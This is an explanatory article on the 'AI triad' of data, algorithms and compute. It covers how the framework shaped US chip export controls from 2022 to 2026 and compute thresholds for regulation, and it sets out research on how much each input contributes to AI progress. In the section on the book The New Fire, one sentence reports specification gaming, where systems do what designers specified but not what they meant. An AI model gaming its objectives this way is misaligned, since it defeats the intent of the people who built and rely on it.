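# The AI Triad: Data, Algorithms and Compute as a Framework for AI Policy

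## What is the AI triad, and what did Buchanan want it to do?

The AI triad describes modern artificial intelligence as the product of three inputs: data, algorithms and computing power. The name comes from Ben Buchanan, a scholar of cyber operations and international security who was then at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group. His August 2020 CSET report, *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, summarized the field in one sentence: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." Buchanan wrote in the introduction that this sentence captures everything policymakers need to know about the technology.

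The sentence begins with machine learning, a term that excludes much of older AI. The dominant method in the previous era was the expert system. Programmers interviewed specialists, turned their answers into formal rules, and had a computer apply the rules. Buchanan's example of this older approach is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 and drew heavily on material that grandmasters had supplied in advance. In machine learning, programmers don't write the rules. Instead of listing suspicious phrases for a spam filter, for example, a programmer might collect a million emails that people have already sorted into spam and not spam, then run a program that finds which features distinguish the two groups.

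That program starts with a mathematical formula full of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are initially set more or less at random. It runs an email through the formula, compares the answer with the human label, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Training consists of repeating this process, email after email, a very large number of times. The resulting model is the formula with its final parameter values, which can then be used on emails that nobody has labelled. Buchanan concentrates on deep learning, the dominant kind of machine learning, in which the formula is a neural network. A neural network consists of many layers of simple calculations, each passing its results to the next.

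The algorithms of the triad are the instructions for doing all this. A researcher explaining the framework in a CSET webinar used the word "in a very general sense" that included new network designs such as the transformer, which dates from 2017 and underlies most large language models. There are three main families. Supervised learning uses labeled examples, like the emails. Unsupervised learning groups similar examples without using labels, and advertisers use it to find audiences. In reinforcement learning, the system acts in an environment and adjusts to rewards and penalties. One reader's summary of Buchanan's report, *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security*, illustrates reinforcement learning with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go purely by playing against itself.

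Data is whatever the system trains on. One dataset usually can't replace another the way one barrel of oil can replace another, so the common comparison of data to oil is misleading. A company can't turn a billion consumer records into a targeting system for an air force, for example. Data also isn't always separate from the other two inputs. AlphaZero's training games came from running the program on a great many processors, so in that case computing power produced the data.

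Compute, the industry's word for computing power, covers both the calculations and the chips that perform them. Many of those chips are graphics processing units (GPUs). Manufacturers first developed GPUs for video games, but they also suit neural networks because they carry out huge numbers of simple operations at once.

Buchanan illustrates the triad with GPT-3, a text generator that OpenAI introduced in May 2020. For data, OpenAI's engineers gathered almost a trillion words and filtered them down to about 540 gigabytes of human writing. The algorithm was a method for predicting the next word in a sentence, with about 175 billion parameters to adjust. For compute, the engineers ran the training for days on high-performance computers. The resulting system could continue a news report or write the next stanza of a poem in the poet's style, and 88 percent of readers found some of its text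 convincingly human.

Buchanan's account is slightly imprecise in two places. It describes an algorithm with 175 billion learned parameters, but training set the values of those parameters, so they are a product of all three inputs. The engineers themselves contributed the design of the network and the rule for adjusting it. Buchanan's figure of "quadrillions of calculations" is also far too low. A network of this type uses nearly all its parameters on every word, which means at least 175 billion multiplications per word, so it passes a quadrillion after about six thousand words. Neither slip mattered much for an official reading the paper in 2020, because the text, the design and the machines were all necessary, and each came from a different kind of supplier.

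### From inputs to levers

Those different suppliers make the triad usable for policy. Buchanan acknowledged that computer scientists had long divided their subject this way, but the CSET report added the argument that the same division could organise a government's decisions. He worried that officials who did not understand AI would become a passive audience for its engineers, and would overlook both what the technology could not yet do and flaws such as hidden bias.

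The triad can inform policy because each input has suppliers whom a government can influence. It can help them produce more, set conditions on how the input is used, or try to keep it from a rival, and the tools for doing so depend on the supplier. Algorithms come from researchers, so if algorithms matter most, talent matters most, and the policy tools are visas, education and retraining.

Data comes from people's daily lives and from the institutions that keep records of them. The reader's summary gives the state a special part here, because governments hold medical records, satellite images and intelligence archives that no company could assemble alone. The levers are then decisions about how to curate such collections and which researchers may use them, together with work against bias. If police and court records carry old prejudices, a system trained on them will reproduce those prejudices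 as neutral-looking predictions. Privacy rules act on the same input from the other side, by limiting what anyone may collect. (The summary mixes its writer's opinions and later events with Buchanan's points, so it is a better guide to the reasoning than to Buchanan's exact list.)

Compute comes from a short chain of chip designers, factories and toolmakers. In a *Foreign Affairs* article from the same summer, which Al Majalla reprinted as *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, Buchanan proposed that the United States consider investing more in research and development, and restricting exports of certain processors or the equipment used to make them. A government could also, as the reader's summary points out, provide computing time to universities and small laboratories, which cannot pay for the largest training runs.

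Researchers have argued for years about which input matters most, as *The LLM Mirage* (2026) recounts in a history of compute-based controls. According to the reader's summary, the lesson of Buchanan's report is that the answer changes as the technology develops, so a government should not concentrate on one input alone.

That argument has some merit. A government can issue visas and subsidise chip factories in the same year, through different departments, without knowing the exact contribution of algorithms. But the reasoning only holds while the government has the resources to pursue every policy and the policies don't conflict. An administration has to choose if it has time for only one big bill, or if it wants to keep chips from a country whose best students it also hopes to recruit. Buchanan made such a choice in the *Foreign Affairs* article, which puts compute ahead of data and algorithms.

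Later writers have mostly used the triad as a checklist. Ritchie Frierson (2024), in *Bolstering U.S. AI Superiority*, went through the three headings for the incoming US Congress:

- For data, a national fund would pay industries such as health care and agriculture to create and share labelled datasets. Ritchie Frierson cites an estimate of $1–2 billion over five years for a national data architecture.
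- For algorithms, the proposals are test centres for military AI, models built for government use, and more visas for AI researchers.
- For compute, they are energy-efficient data centres and research into tamper-resistant chips.

Export limits, which are prominent in Buchanan's article, do not appear, so two people can evidently use the same three inputs to propose rather different programmes.

Velasco, Adan and colleagues (2026), in *Financing the AI Triad*, moved the framework further from its origins in US–China rivalry by asking how low- and lower-middle-income countries could pay for their own AI capacity. They treat each input as necessary but not sufficient. They match funding to the stage of development, with sovereign loans and technical assistance grants for a first data centre or research group, and a larger share of private capital once mature systems are ready to spread. The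 International AI Safety Report 2026 still uses the three-way division.

### The list before Buchanan

The computer scientists whom Buchanan credits include those behind two earlier OpenAI texts. *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* began in 2018 with "Three factors drive the advance of AI" and listed algorithmic innovation, data and compute. Data included interactive environments, so the list also covered systems like AlphaZero. Three months before the CSET report, Hernandez and Brown (2020) opened *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* with nearly the same sentence. Both texts used the list for measurement. Compute is easy to count, but progress in algorithms is hard to quantify. Hernandez and Brown measured it by tracking how much less compute it took, year by year, to match an old result.

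An earlier version of the triad, in Cronin's (2016) *The dynamic forces shaping AI*, an essay for the technology publisher O'Reilly, had four parts: data, compute, algorithms "and the talent to put it all together". Cronin assumed that all four were necessary and asked which were scarce. In 2016 algorithms were free to download. Compute was cheap, since a machine that would have ranked at or near the top of the world's supercomputers in the early 1990s could be rented for about a dollar an hour. Skilled people were hard to find. Large datasets were the hardest to get, because collecting them could take the money and market position of a company like Google or Facebook, and their owners guarded them closely.

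Cronin did not expect this order to last. Around the turn of the century, companies relied much more on secret algorithms to set themselves apart, and few people realized how much data they would need. New chip designs might make computing expensive again, or changing public attitudes to privacy might make data harder to gather.

This is good evidence that priorities change, and they soon changed again. Cronin had called compute "fully commoditized" in 2016. Four years later, in CSET's extract from *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, Buchanan complained that policy discussions treated it as "a boring commodity" when progress in AI depended on it. A start-up could rent a single machine cheaply, but compute had become a strategic good for a company training something like GPT-3.

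Cronin listed talent as an ingredient like the others. Buchanan instead places it under algorithms, as the thing to pursue if algorithms matter most. Some critics have therefore said that the triad leaves talent out.

### *The New Fire*

Buchanan and Andrew Imbrie, a colleague from CSET, reworked the triad for general readers in *The New Fire* (MIT Press, March 2022). They were tired of hearing AI compared with electricity because, as the IET's *Book review* explains, people have had a couple of centuries to make electricity safe, cheap and reliable, and AI is nowhere near that point. They preferred to compare AI with fire, which can warm a house or burn it down.

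Data, algorithms and compute are the sparks in this metaphor. Each has a chapter in the first part, "Ignition", which describes machines that beat people at chess, Go and the video game StarCraft. Speed is a large part of the comparison. Frank Diana's 2022 blog post on *The New Fire* quotes Buchanan and Imbrie calling AI a force "essentially defined by the exponential growth of its core components". The second part, "Fuel", covers what people do with AI, including invention, killing, hacking and lying.

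A chapter called "Failure", between the sparks and the fuel, covers problems that the 13-word sentence leaves out. A developer with plenty of all three inputs can still build a system that does the wrong thing. The cyber analyst James Voorhees summarizes the problems in a book review for The Cipher Brief. Amazon trained a hiring program on its own records, and it overwhelmingly recommended men. Many systems give answers that nobody can explain. Others do exactly what their designers specified but not what they meant, a problem called specification gaming.

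Much of the rest of the book is an argument among three camps. Evangelists, in Voorhees's summary, see no downside to AI if people manage it well. Warriors may see both its benefits and its dangers but want it to serve national security. Cassandras, named after the Trojan prophetess, expect disaster. Warriors and Cassandras disagree most sharply about autonomous weapons. Cassandras think nobody can manage the risks, while warriors think somebody can, and fear that China will gain an advantage by building such weapons if the United States does not. In an interview for Bocconi University's *Humans Lead the 'AI Triad'*, Imbrie described the camps as less separate, saying that a person can believe in AI's value to science and still see the dangers, or care about its military significance and support safety testing.

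The triad doesn't settle which of these camps is right. All three could accept the 13-word sentence, since they disagree over what to do with the technology and who should control it. Buchanan and Imbrie answer that people decide. Ringquist (2024), in a review also titled *The New Fire*, quotes their book's line that technology "shapes and is shaped by human choices and society". They apply this above all to the fear that AI favours dictatorships, which they regard as a possible outcome that democracies can still prevent. Their answer is partly an exhortation, and hard to test as a prediction, but it changes where people fit in the framework. The 2020 report treated people as the lever behind one input, whereas Imbrie, in the Bocconi interview, said they underlie all three as the designers, developers and users of the technology.

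By the time the book appeared, both writers worked in government, Imbrie at the State Department and Buchanan at the White House. Buchanan later told ChinaTalk, in *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, that a small group at the White House spent 2021 and 2022 putting export controls on chips in place.

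## Why did policymakers single out compute, and what followed?

The White House group concentrated on chips because its members believed that compute drove progress in AI more than most people realized, and that a government could control chips more easily than data or algorithms. These beliefs rest on different evidence, and either could be true without the other.

### The importance of compute

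The best-known case for compute is "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by Rich Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning. Sutton saw a recurring pattern in seventy years of AI research. Researchers built their own knowledge of chess, Go, speech or vision into programs, which helped for a while. Then a more general method, based on search or learning, kept improving as computers got faster and won by a wide margin. The essay is persuasive about these cases, though Sutton chose them. It is also partly a claim about algorithms, since the winning methods were the ones that could use extra computation.

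In January 2020 Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues put numbers on the idea in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained language models of many sizes on varying amounts of text and recorded each model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word. As long as neither the size of the model nor the supply of text held training back, the loss L fell with training compute C roughly as

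L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Increasing compute tenfold multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of 11 percent. The next tenfold increase cuts the remaining loss by another 11 percent. That is a modest improvement for ten times the cost, but some of the trends held across more than seven orders of magnitude, so a company could estimate what a bigger training run would achieve before paying for it. A company that bought more chips but kept the same small model and dataset would not get the full improvement, because the law describes what happens when all three inputs grow together.

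Buchanan told ChinaTalk in late 2025 that the scaling laws were the "real turning point" and that GPT-3 then supplied more evidence. The *Foreign Affairs* article, which called for putting compute ahead of data, followed in the summer of 2020. According to the extract published by CSET, China was already doing well in both data and algorithms, and advanced chips were "a powerful point of leverage between nations". An input can be important without providing such leverage, as with mathematics, which is essential to AI but which no country can stop another from using.

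### Why chips are easier to control

In *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Hwang described chips as the "tangible material" on which learning algorithms run. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield et al., 2024) built on that observation to argue for compute governance, and identified four properties that make compute practical to regulate.

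Compute is easier to detect than data or algorithms. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, in buildings with unusual power supplies and cooling that an inspector or an electricity company can notice. A dataset fits on a few drives, and an algorithm may fit in an email. Small training runs are much harder to spot, so detectability helps policymakers mainly with frontier models.

Compute is also excludable, meaning that suppliers can deny people access to it. A chip can only be in one place, and people who don't have it can't use it, whereas anyone with a dataset or research paper can copy it for almost nothing and keep the original. Renting chips makes this difference smaller, because a company can run its programs over the internet on chips in another country.

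Compute is also easier to measure than data or algorithms. Regulators can count the chips in a cluster and look up their speed to work out how much computing it can do. Developers can estimate the compute for training a language model as about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or word fragment) in the training text. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, this gives about 3 × 10^23 operations. Data has no such common unit, and researchers can measure progress in algorithms only indirectly, by the compute it saves.

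The fourth property is a concentrated supply chain. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made over 90 percent of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. CSIS's *Blocking China’s Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security* reports that firms in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands account for nearly 90 percent of sales of chipmaking equipment. Data and algorithms come from far more people and places. Concentration depends on the market, unlike the other three properties, which follow from chips being physical objects, and customers who lose access to that market have a reason to change it.

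A government could rely on these properties even if better algorithms had produced most of the progress in AI, because the input that explains most of the change over time need not be the one that separates two rivals. Suppose that over a few years new methods made training ten times more efficient, while the supply of compute tripled. Algorithms would account for more of the growth. But methods spread through papers and through employees who change jobs, so two rival countries may end up with much the same ones. If they did, a country with five times as many chips would still have five times the effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better methods.

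American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* makes a version of this argument. It credits China with advantages in data, manufacturing and human capital, and treats compute as one of the few inputs the United States can still restrict. The argument fails if the rival can get enough chips elsewhere for its purposes, or develops better methods and keeps them to itself.

### From theory to rule

The people who took these ideas into government in 2021 included Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra, Chris McGuire, Saif Khan and Teddy Collins. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, listened to them while most of Washington was thinking about COVID, Afghanistan and Ukraine. Several of them had already published the theory in 2019 and 2020. Getting agencies to agree was harder and took until the autumn of 2022. At one meeting, someone told "Professor Buchanan" that he had worked out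 the theory but the people in the room were dealing with practice.

The triad was not the only argument for the policy, and perhaps not the main one for many of the officials who had to approve it. Buchanan said that the government had justified the controls by citing nuclear weapons and codebreaking first, and very powerful AI after that. He also distinguished the controls from the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes American chip factories, which people could support simply because they wanted more chips made at home. A 2024 Commerce Department rule, reproduced by FR Tracker, presents the 2022 controls as a response to the risks of AI, but its examples are electronic warfare, radar, signals intelligence and mass surveillance, none of which depends on the scaling laws continuing to hold. An official could have signed the rule without having heard of the triad, though the people pressing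 for it had the triad in mind.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, issued the first version of these rules on October 7, 2022. They restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips, supercomputer parts and equipment for making advanced chips. They also covered chips made abroad with American technology, which left China with "few options for sourcing advanced chips from abroad" (Bradford, Li and Waxman, 2025).

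The rule left one option open because it covered a chip only if it was powerful and also exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia slowed down the connections and legally sold the resulting A800 and H800. In October 2023 the bureau dropped the connection test. It now used total processing performance (TPP), which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic, and performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that he would have used the 2023 measure from the start and acted sooner on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that supplies an AI processor with data. The bureau didn't restrict that memory until December 2024.

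His larger regret was that the government negotiated over equipment with the Dutch and the Japanese, who announced their own controls in March 2023, when it could have used its claim over foreign products containing American technology to impose a blanket ban. Jordan Schneider, the interviewer, pointed out that exports of chipmaking equipment to China had doubled after the controls began, and that the United States might list one factory and leave out the one across the street.

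### Reversals, 2025–2026

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration extended the controls worldwide with the AI diffusion rule. According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), the rule required licenses for advanced chips globally and also covered the weights, or final parameter values, of some closed models. The administration was trying to control finished models as well as the hardware behind them, although anyone with access to the weights can copy them. Companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025, before most of the rule's requirements took effect, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it.

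Policy on direct sales to China changed direction more than once. According to KubeDojo's *The Chip War*, Nvidia disclosed in April 2025 that it needed a license to sell China the H20, a chip it had weakened to fit the 2023 limits. The administration allowed those sales again that summer. After a summit with Xi Jinping later in the year, President Trump said approved Chinese customers could buy the much stronger H200.

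Under the January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026), the government reviews applications for such licenses case by case instead of presuming it will refuse them. The rule covers chips with a TPP below 21,000, a ceiling more than four times the main 2023 limit. An exporter must show that its sales to China won't make American customers wait longer for chips, and may ship to China no more than half the number it ships to customers in the United States. A laboratory in the United States must also test samples. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips pass through the United States on their way to China, and the government charges a 25 percent tariff when they enter.

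Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, but Beijing then limited imports. The first H200s arrived in August 2026 under China's own import licenses (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*), and most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. By November, about 600,000 were sitting in Hong Kong (AsiaOne, 2026, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*). Nvidia said on November 17, without giving a reason, that it was no longer shipping licensed chips of this generation to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth there in the previous quarter.

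That same week the government restricted Chinese companies' ability to rent advanced chips abroad. Since 2009 it had held that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company could therefore use chips in Malaysia that nobody could legally ship to it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to supply advanced chips to any data center in the world that provides large amounts of compute to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Retailers' and social media companies' recommendation systems are exempt. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials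 see a high risk of diversion, though companies with headquarters in the United States don't need one if they meet reporting requirements. It formally repeals the diffusion rule, including its control on model weights.

The bureau dated its press release November 15 and filed the rule's text on November 16. The rule took effect on publication, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms was November 19. Data centers that were already serving the affected customers have 90 days, until about February 17, 2027, to get a license. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) instead reported that the 90 days were for companies with pending or ongoing chip sales.

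### Compute thresholds

Because compute is easy to measure, policymakers also used it to choose which models to regulate. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, about 300 times the figure for GPT-3. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold. Since August 2025, it has presumed that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties, although the developer can contest the presumption. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, including those used in later rounds of training.

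A compute threshold lets a regulator sort models before anyone has tested them. But compute is only a proxy for what a model can do. As methods improve, models can reach the same ability with less compute and fall below a fixed threshold.

The November rule limits capacity instead. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at a total TPP of 12 million in one data center or several linked ones, which about 760 H200s would reach. At typical efficiency, a cluster that size would take around ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The rule therefore affects customers who are far from training a frontier model, including many who only want to run one.

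### Did the controls push China to build its own chips?

Buchanan's 2020 report warned that chip controls could help the United States for years but also push China to build its own chip industry. That industry has grown. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026), citing the research firm IDC, reports that Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, 44 percent fewer than a year earlier. Huawei shipped 572,000, up from just over 300,000, and nine of the eleven Chinese suppliers that IDC follows increased their shipments.

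These figures count chips rather than computing power, so they probably overstate the Chinese suppliers' position. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, reports that Nvidia still leads in the most demanding work. Some of Huawei's chips may not have been Chinese-made. CSIS repeats an allegation that Huawei obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies.

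It is harder to say how much of the growth the controls caused. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* argues that Chinese leaders identified advanced chips as a strategic weakness over a decade ago, and have since tried both to buy American chips and to replace them. Consistent with that view, when Washington offered the H200 in 2026, Beijing held most of them back, which counts against the idea that selling chips would keep China dependent. But Beijing made that decision after more than three years of controls had shown how quickly the supply could stop. Without the controls, many Chinese companies would also have kept buying from Nvidia. Instead, Huawei gained customers it had struggled to win, while gaps in the equipment rules let Chinese factories keep buying the machines they needed. The controls probably sped up a project that China would have pursued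 anyway.

The think tank CNAS (2023) objected early on, in a related criticism, that the controls were too blunt because they applied to harmless commercial buyers as well as military ones. It also warned that they could erode the market dominance of US firms. Compute is controllable partly because of that dominance, so a government that uses the controls heavily may weaken its own ability to restrict access to compute.

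CNAS also called the controls too leaky. Analysts cited by CSIS estimate that more than a million downgraded Nvidia chips have reached China through gray markets, but that number is hard to interpret because Nvidia designed its downgraded chips for legal sale there. The Chip Security Act, a May 2025 Senate bill, would require advanced chips to have location verification. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that weak enforcement was the best argument against the policy, since the bureau is chronically short of money, but he thought the government could and should fix that. More money may not be enough, as The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that the head of the bureau pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster.

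Better enforcement doesn't stop developers from training models that need little compute. The usual example is DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. The company put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research. But it used 2,048 H800s, chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rule. The case therefore supports Buchanan's regret about the choice of measure at least as well as it supports the view that chips don't matter. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said earlier that year that the company's problem was access to advanced chips, not money.

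Buchanan made only a limited claim for the policy, that a lead in compute "buys us time", and he said the government would get "zero points" if it wasted that time. He divided the competition with China into building the best models, spreading them around the world and using them for national security, and thought compute helped most with the first. To show that the country that invents a technology may not be the one that learns to use it, he gave the example of the tank, which Britain and France invented but Germany worked out how to use.

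On this view, Huawei's growth does not show that the controls failed, since the 2020 report predicted something like it. This defense still requires an estimate of how long the controls delayed China. Epoch AI, a research group, calculated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, but nobody knows what the gap would have been without the controls.

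## How much does each input contribute to AI progress?

Working out how long the chip controls delayed China requires an estimate of how much AI progress comes from chips and how much from better ways of using them. Researchers usually start with the measure that Hernandez and Brown used, the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, which is now often called software progress. If a developer can now match an old model with a tenth of the compute, the efficiency gain is tenfold. Effective compute E is this gain, G, times training compute C:

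E = G × C

Because the two factors multiply, researchers compare them in logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition:

log E = log G + log C

The best-known figures come from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu et al., 2024). *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) summarizes the earlier paper's result as a 22,000-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023, while training compute rose by about seven factors of ten. The efficiency gain equals 4.34 factors of ten, so effective compute, which combines the two, grew by 11.34. On this logarithmic scale, software accounts for about 38 percent of the growth and compute for about 62 percent.

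Those percentages are less exact than they look. The 2024 paper used 231 models and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). Over ten years, halving every 14.3 months would reduce the compute needed about 340-fold, while halving every 4.5 months would reduce it about 100-million-fold. Assuming the same growth in compute in both cases, software's share could be anywhere from 27 to 53 percent.

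The paper also assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given date. Ho, writing for Epoch AI in 2026, called this assumption "clearly false". If the companies with the most compute also had the best methods, a statistical model could easily attribute the effect of one to the other. Ho cites the researcher Parker Whitfill's argument that progress could be up to nine times slower than the paper estimated, and calls it a potentially devastating rebuttal.

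### Frontier models and small ones

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, dropped the assumption that all developers are equally good. They took 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, and fitted this equation:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log c + δ + ν + ε

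Here y is a model's score and c is its training compute. The term δ depends only on when the model came out, so it measures methods that the whole field shares. The term ν depends only on the developer and covers private techniques and datasets. The term ε covers anything specific to the individual model. The left side uses the log-odds of the score to keep predictions between 0 and 100 percent. A tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds by 0.79, which is enough to raise a model's score from 50 percent to about 69 percent.

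Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute explains 80–90 percent of performance at the frontier, and 88 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 was the best model in the latest part of the data, and it used nearly 5,000 times as much compute as Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model in the earliest part. Shared methods improved 7.5-fold over the same period.

The 5,000-fold rise probably exaggerates how far the frontier moved. OpenAI had released GPT-4, a stronger model than Llama 2 70B, in March 2023, and starting the comparison with it would almost certainly show a much smaller increase. The conclusion also applies only to the best models. Across all 809 models, compute explained 32 percent of the variation in scores.

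The results differ again when the goal is only to reach a fixed score. Among major developers, the minimum compute needed to score 15 percent on the test, after correcting for guessing, fell 50-fold over the period. With smaller developers included, it fell nearly 8,000-fold. Shared and private methods contributed about equally. Some developers got up to 61 times more out of their compute than the small developers used as the baseline, and efficiency could vary 40-fold even between models from the same company.

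A country needs a great deal of compute to build the world's best model, but less each year to match abilities that already exist. Restrictions on chips can therefore delay access to a particular ability, but they seem unlikely to prevent it for good.

### When an algorithm's value depends on compute

All of this assumes that researchers produce the efficiency gain separately from the growth in compute. Gundlach and colleagues tested that assumption with experiments. They began with ablations, which measure how much worse a system gets when one component is removed or replaced. They replaced components of a small transformer, such as the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the parameters), and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach the same loss.

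Most of the components individually less than doubled training efficiency. The experiments also covered the move from LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), an older design for processing language, to transformers. Together, all the changes made training 7.9 times more efficient, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying their separate effects. Even with generous allowances for improvements they did not test, Gundlach and colleagues could explain a gain of less than 100-fold at this scale, which left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

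They then trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes. The transformer's loss fell faster as compute increased, so its advantage grew with the size of the training run, even though neither design changed. It was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at one level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a better level, which took more compute to reach. If the trend continues to about 10^22 operations, typical of training runs in 2023, an early transformer would be 352 times as efficient as an LSTM.

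This is a scale-dependent improvement, a change in method whose efficiency gain grows as more compute is used. Gundlach and colleagues identified one other, a change in how developers divide compute between a bigger model and more training text. Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 scaling laws favored spending most of any additional compute on a bigger model. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues, whose work produced DeepMind's Chinchilla model, found that developers should increase model size and training text in equal proportion. The earlier advice wasted little compute in small training runs but more in large ones. Correcting it improved efficiency by another 3.7-fold at 2023 scale.

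The remaining improvements contributed a factor of only 2.6, bringing the total reconstructed gain to about 3,360-fold. On a base-10 log scale, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of that gain ((2.55 + 0.57)/3.53).

If that is right, G depends partly on C, and there is no single correct way to divide the credit between them. Suppose researchers had invented nothing after the transformer in 2017, while companies kept buying chips. The transformer's measured advantage over the LSTM would still have grown every year, and a study of historical models could have recorded that growth as steady algorithmic progress.

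The rate also depends on the choice of baseline. Gundlach and colleagues use the example of mixture-of-experts models, which are transformers that use only part of the network for each word. As compute grows, the efficiency of these models rises by about 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs. When measured against ordinary transformers, they stay twice as efficient, so the growth rate is zero. This implies that a government that limits a rival's chips also limits how much the rival gains from adopting a new method, even if the method is public.

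The extrapolation is the weak point, because the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 operations and the 2023 figure extends the trend across about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two slopes by 25 percent in either direction and found that the scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain, but that doesn't test whether the trends stay straight that far. Better tuning might also have helped the LSTMs, which few people have tried to scale. The 88 percent figure is still a good reason to doubt that algorithms and compute are separate, but it isn't a reliable way to predict how much either will matter.

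### Where the data goes

The equation for effective compute has no term for data, whose contribution ends up under the other two inputs.

Training compute is estimated at six operations per parameter per token, so doubling the amount of text while keeping the model the same size doubles compute, and the extra text is counted as compute. In recent years, training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year, and training datasets have grown about 2.5-fold a year. Since log 2.5 is 57 percent of log 5, more than half of the growth in "compute" may have been growth in data.

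Better data counts as algorithmic progress. If a company removes spam and duplicates from its dataset and reaches the same score with half the compute, the efficiency gain G doubles, even though the algorithm hasn't changed. The Chinchilla correction also counts as an algorithmic improvement, though in practice it led developers to train on more text.

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in 2025 that most of what is called algorithmic progress is really progress in data. As Ho, writing for Epoch AI, describes the argument, developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered and often synthetic (AI-generated) text, aimed at the tasks they want their models to do well. They also spend heavily on this data, and Surge AI, one supplier, has had revenue of more than $1 billion.

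Ho finds this plausible because algorithms alone seem to have changed too little to explain the gains. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency had grown tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, yet their designs are not very different. Ho thinks better data and scale-dependent improvements both played an important part, but isn't sure that either explanation is right.

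Some of the gain that seems to come from data actually comes from compute used to train another model. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the abilities of Google's BERT model with about 3 percent of the training compute. That 3 percent leaves out the compute Google used to train BERT, so an analyst who looks only at the small model will overestimate the improvement in efficiency.

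Patel and Han (2026) ran a more direct test in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They chose a public model design and a public dataset to represent each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained many combinations of old and new designs and datasets. With 10^19 operations, switching from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one improved efficiency 12-fold, while switching from the 2019 design to the 2025 one improved it 3.7-fold.

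This supports Millidge, but only for small models and fairly easy tests. Patel and Han point out that a small model has little spare capacity for bad text, while a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. They also argue that much research on model design was valuable because it made very large training runs possible, and that measuring efficiency in small runs does not capture this benefit.

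The gains are also uneven across abilities. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used about 7,000 model versions to estimate the best score developers could get from a given amount of compute. On four of six benchmarks, limits estimated from earlier models still held for later ones, but in mathematical reasoning the limit kept rising. Mertens and colleagues likewise found that shared methods improved faster on a mathematics test, 11-fold compared with 7.5-fold. This pattern is consistent with developers collecting data for particular skills, though new training methods could also produce it.

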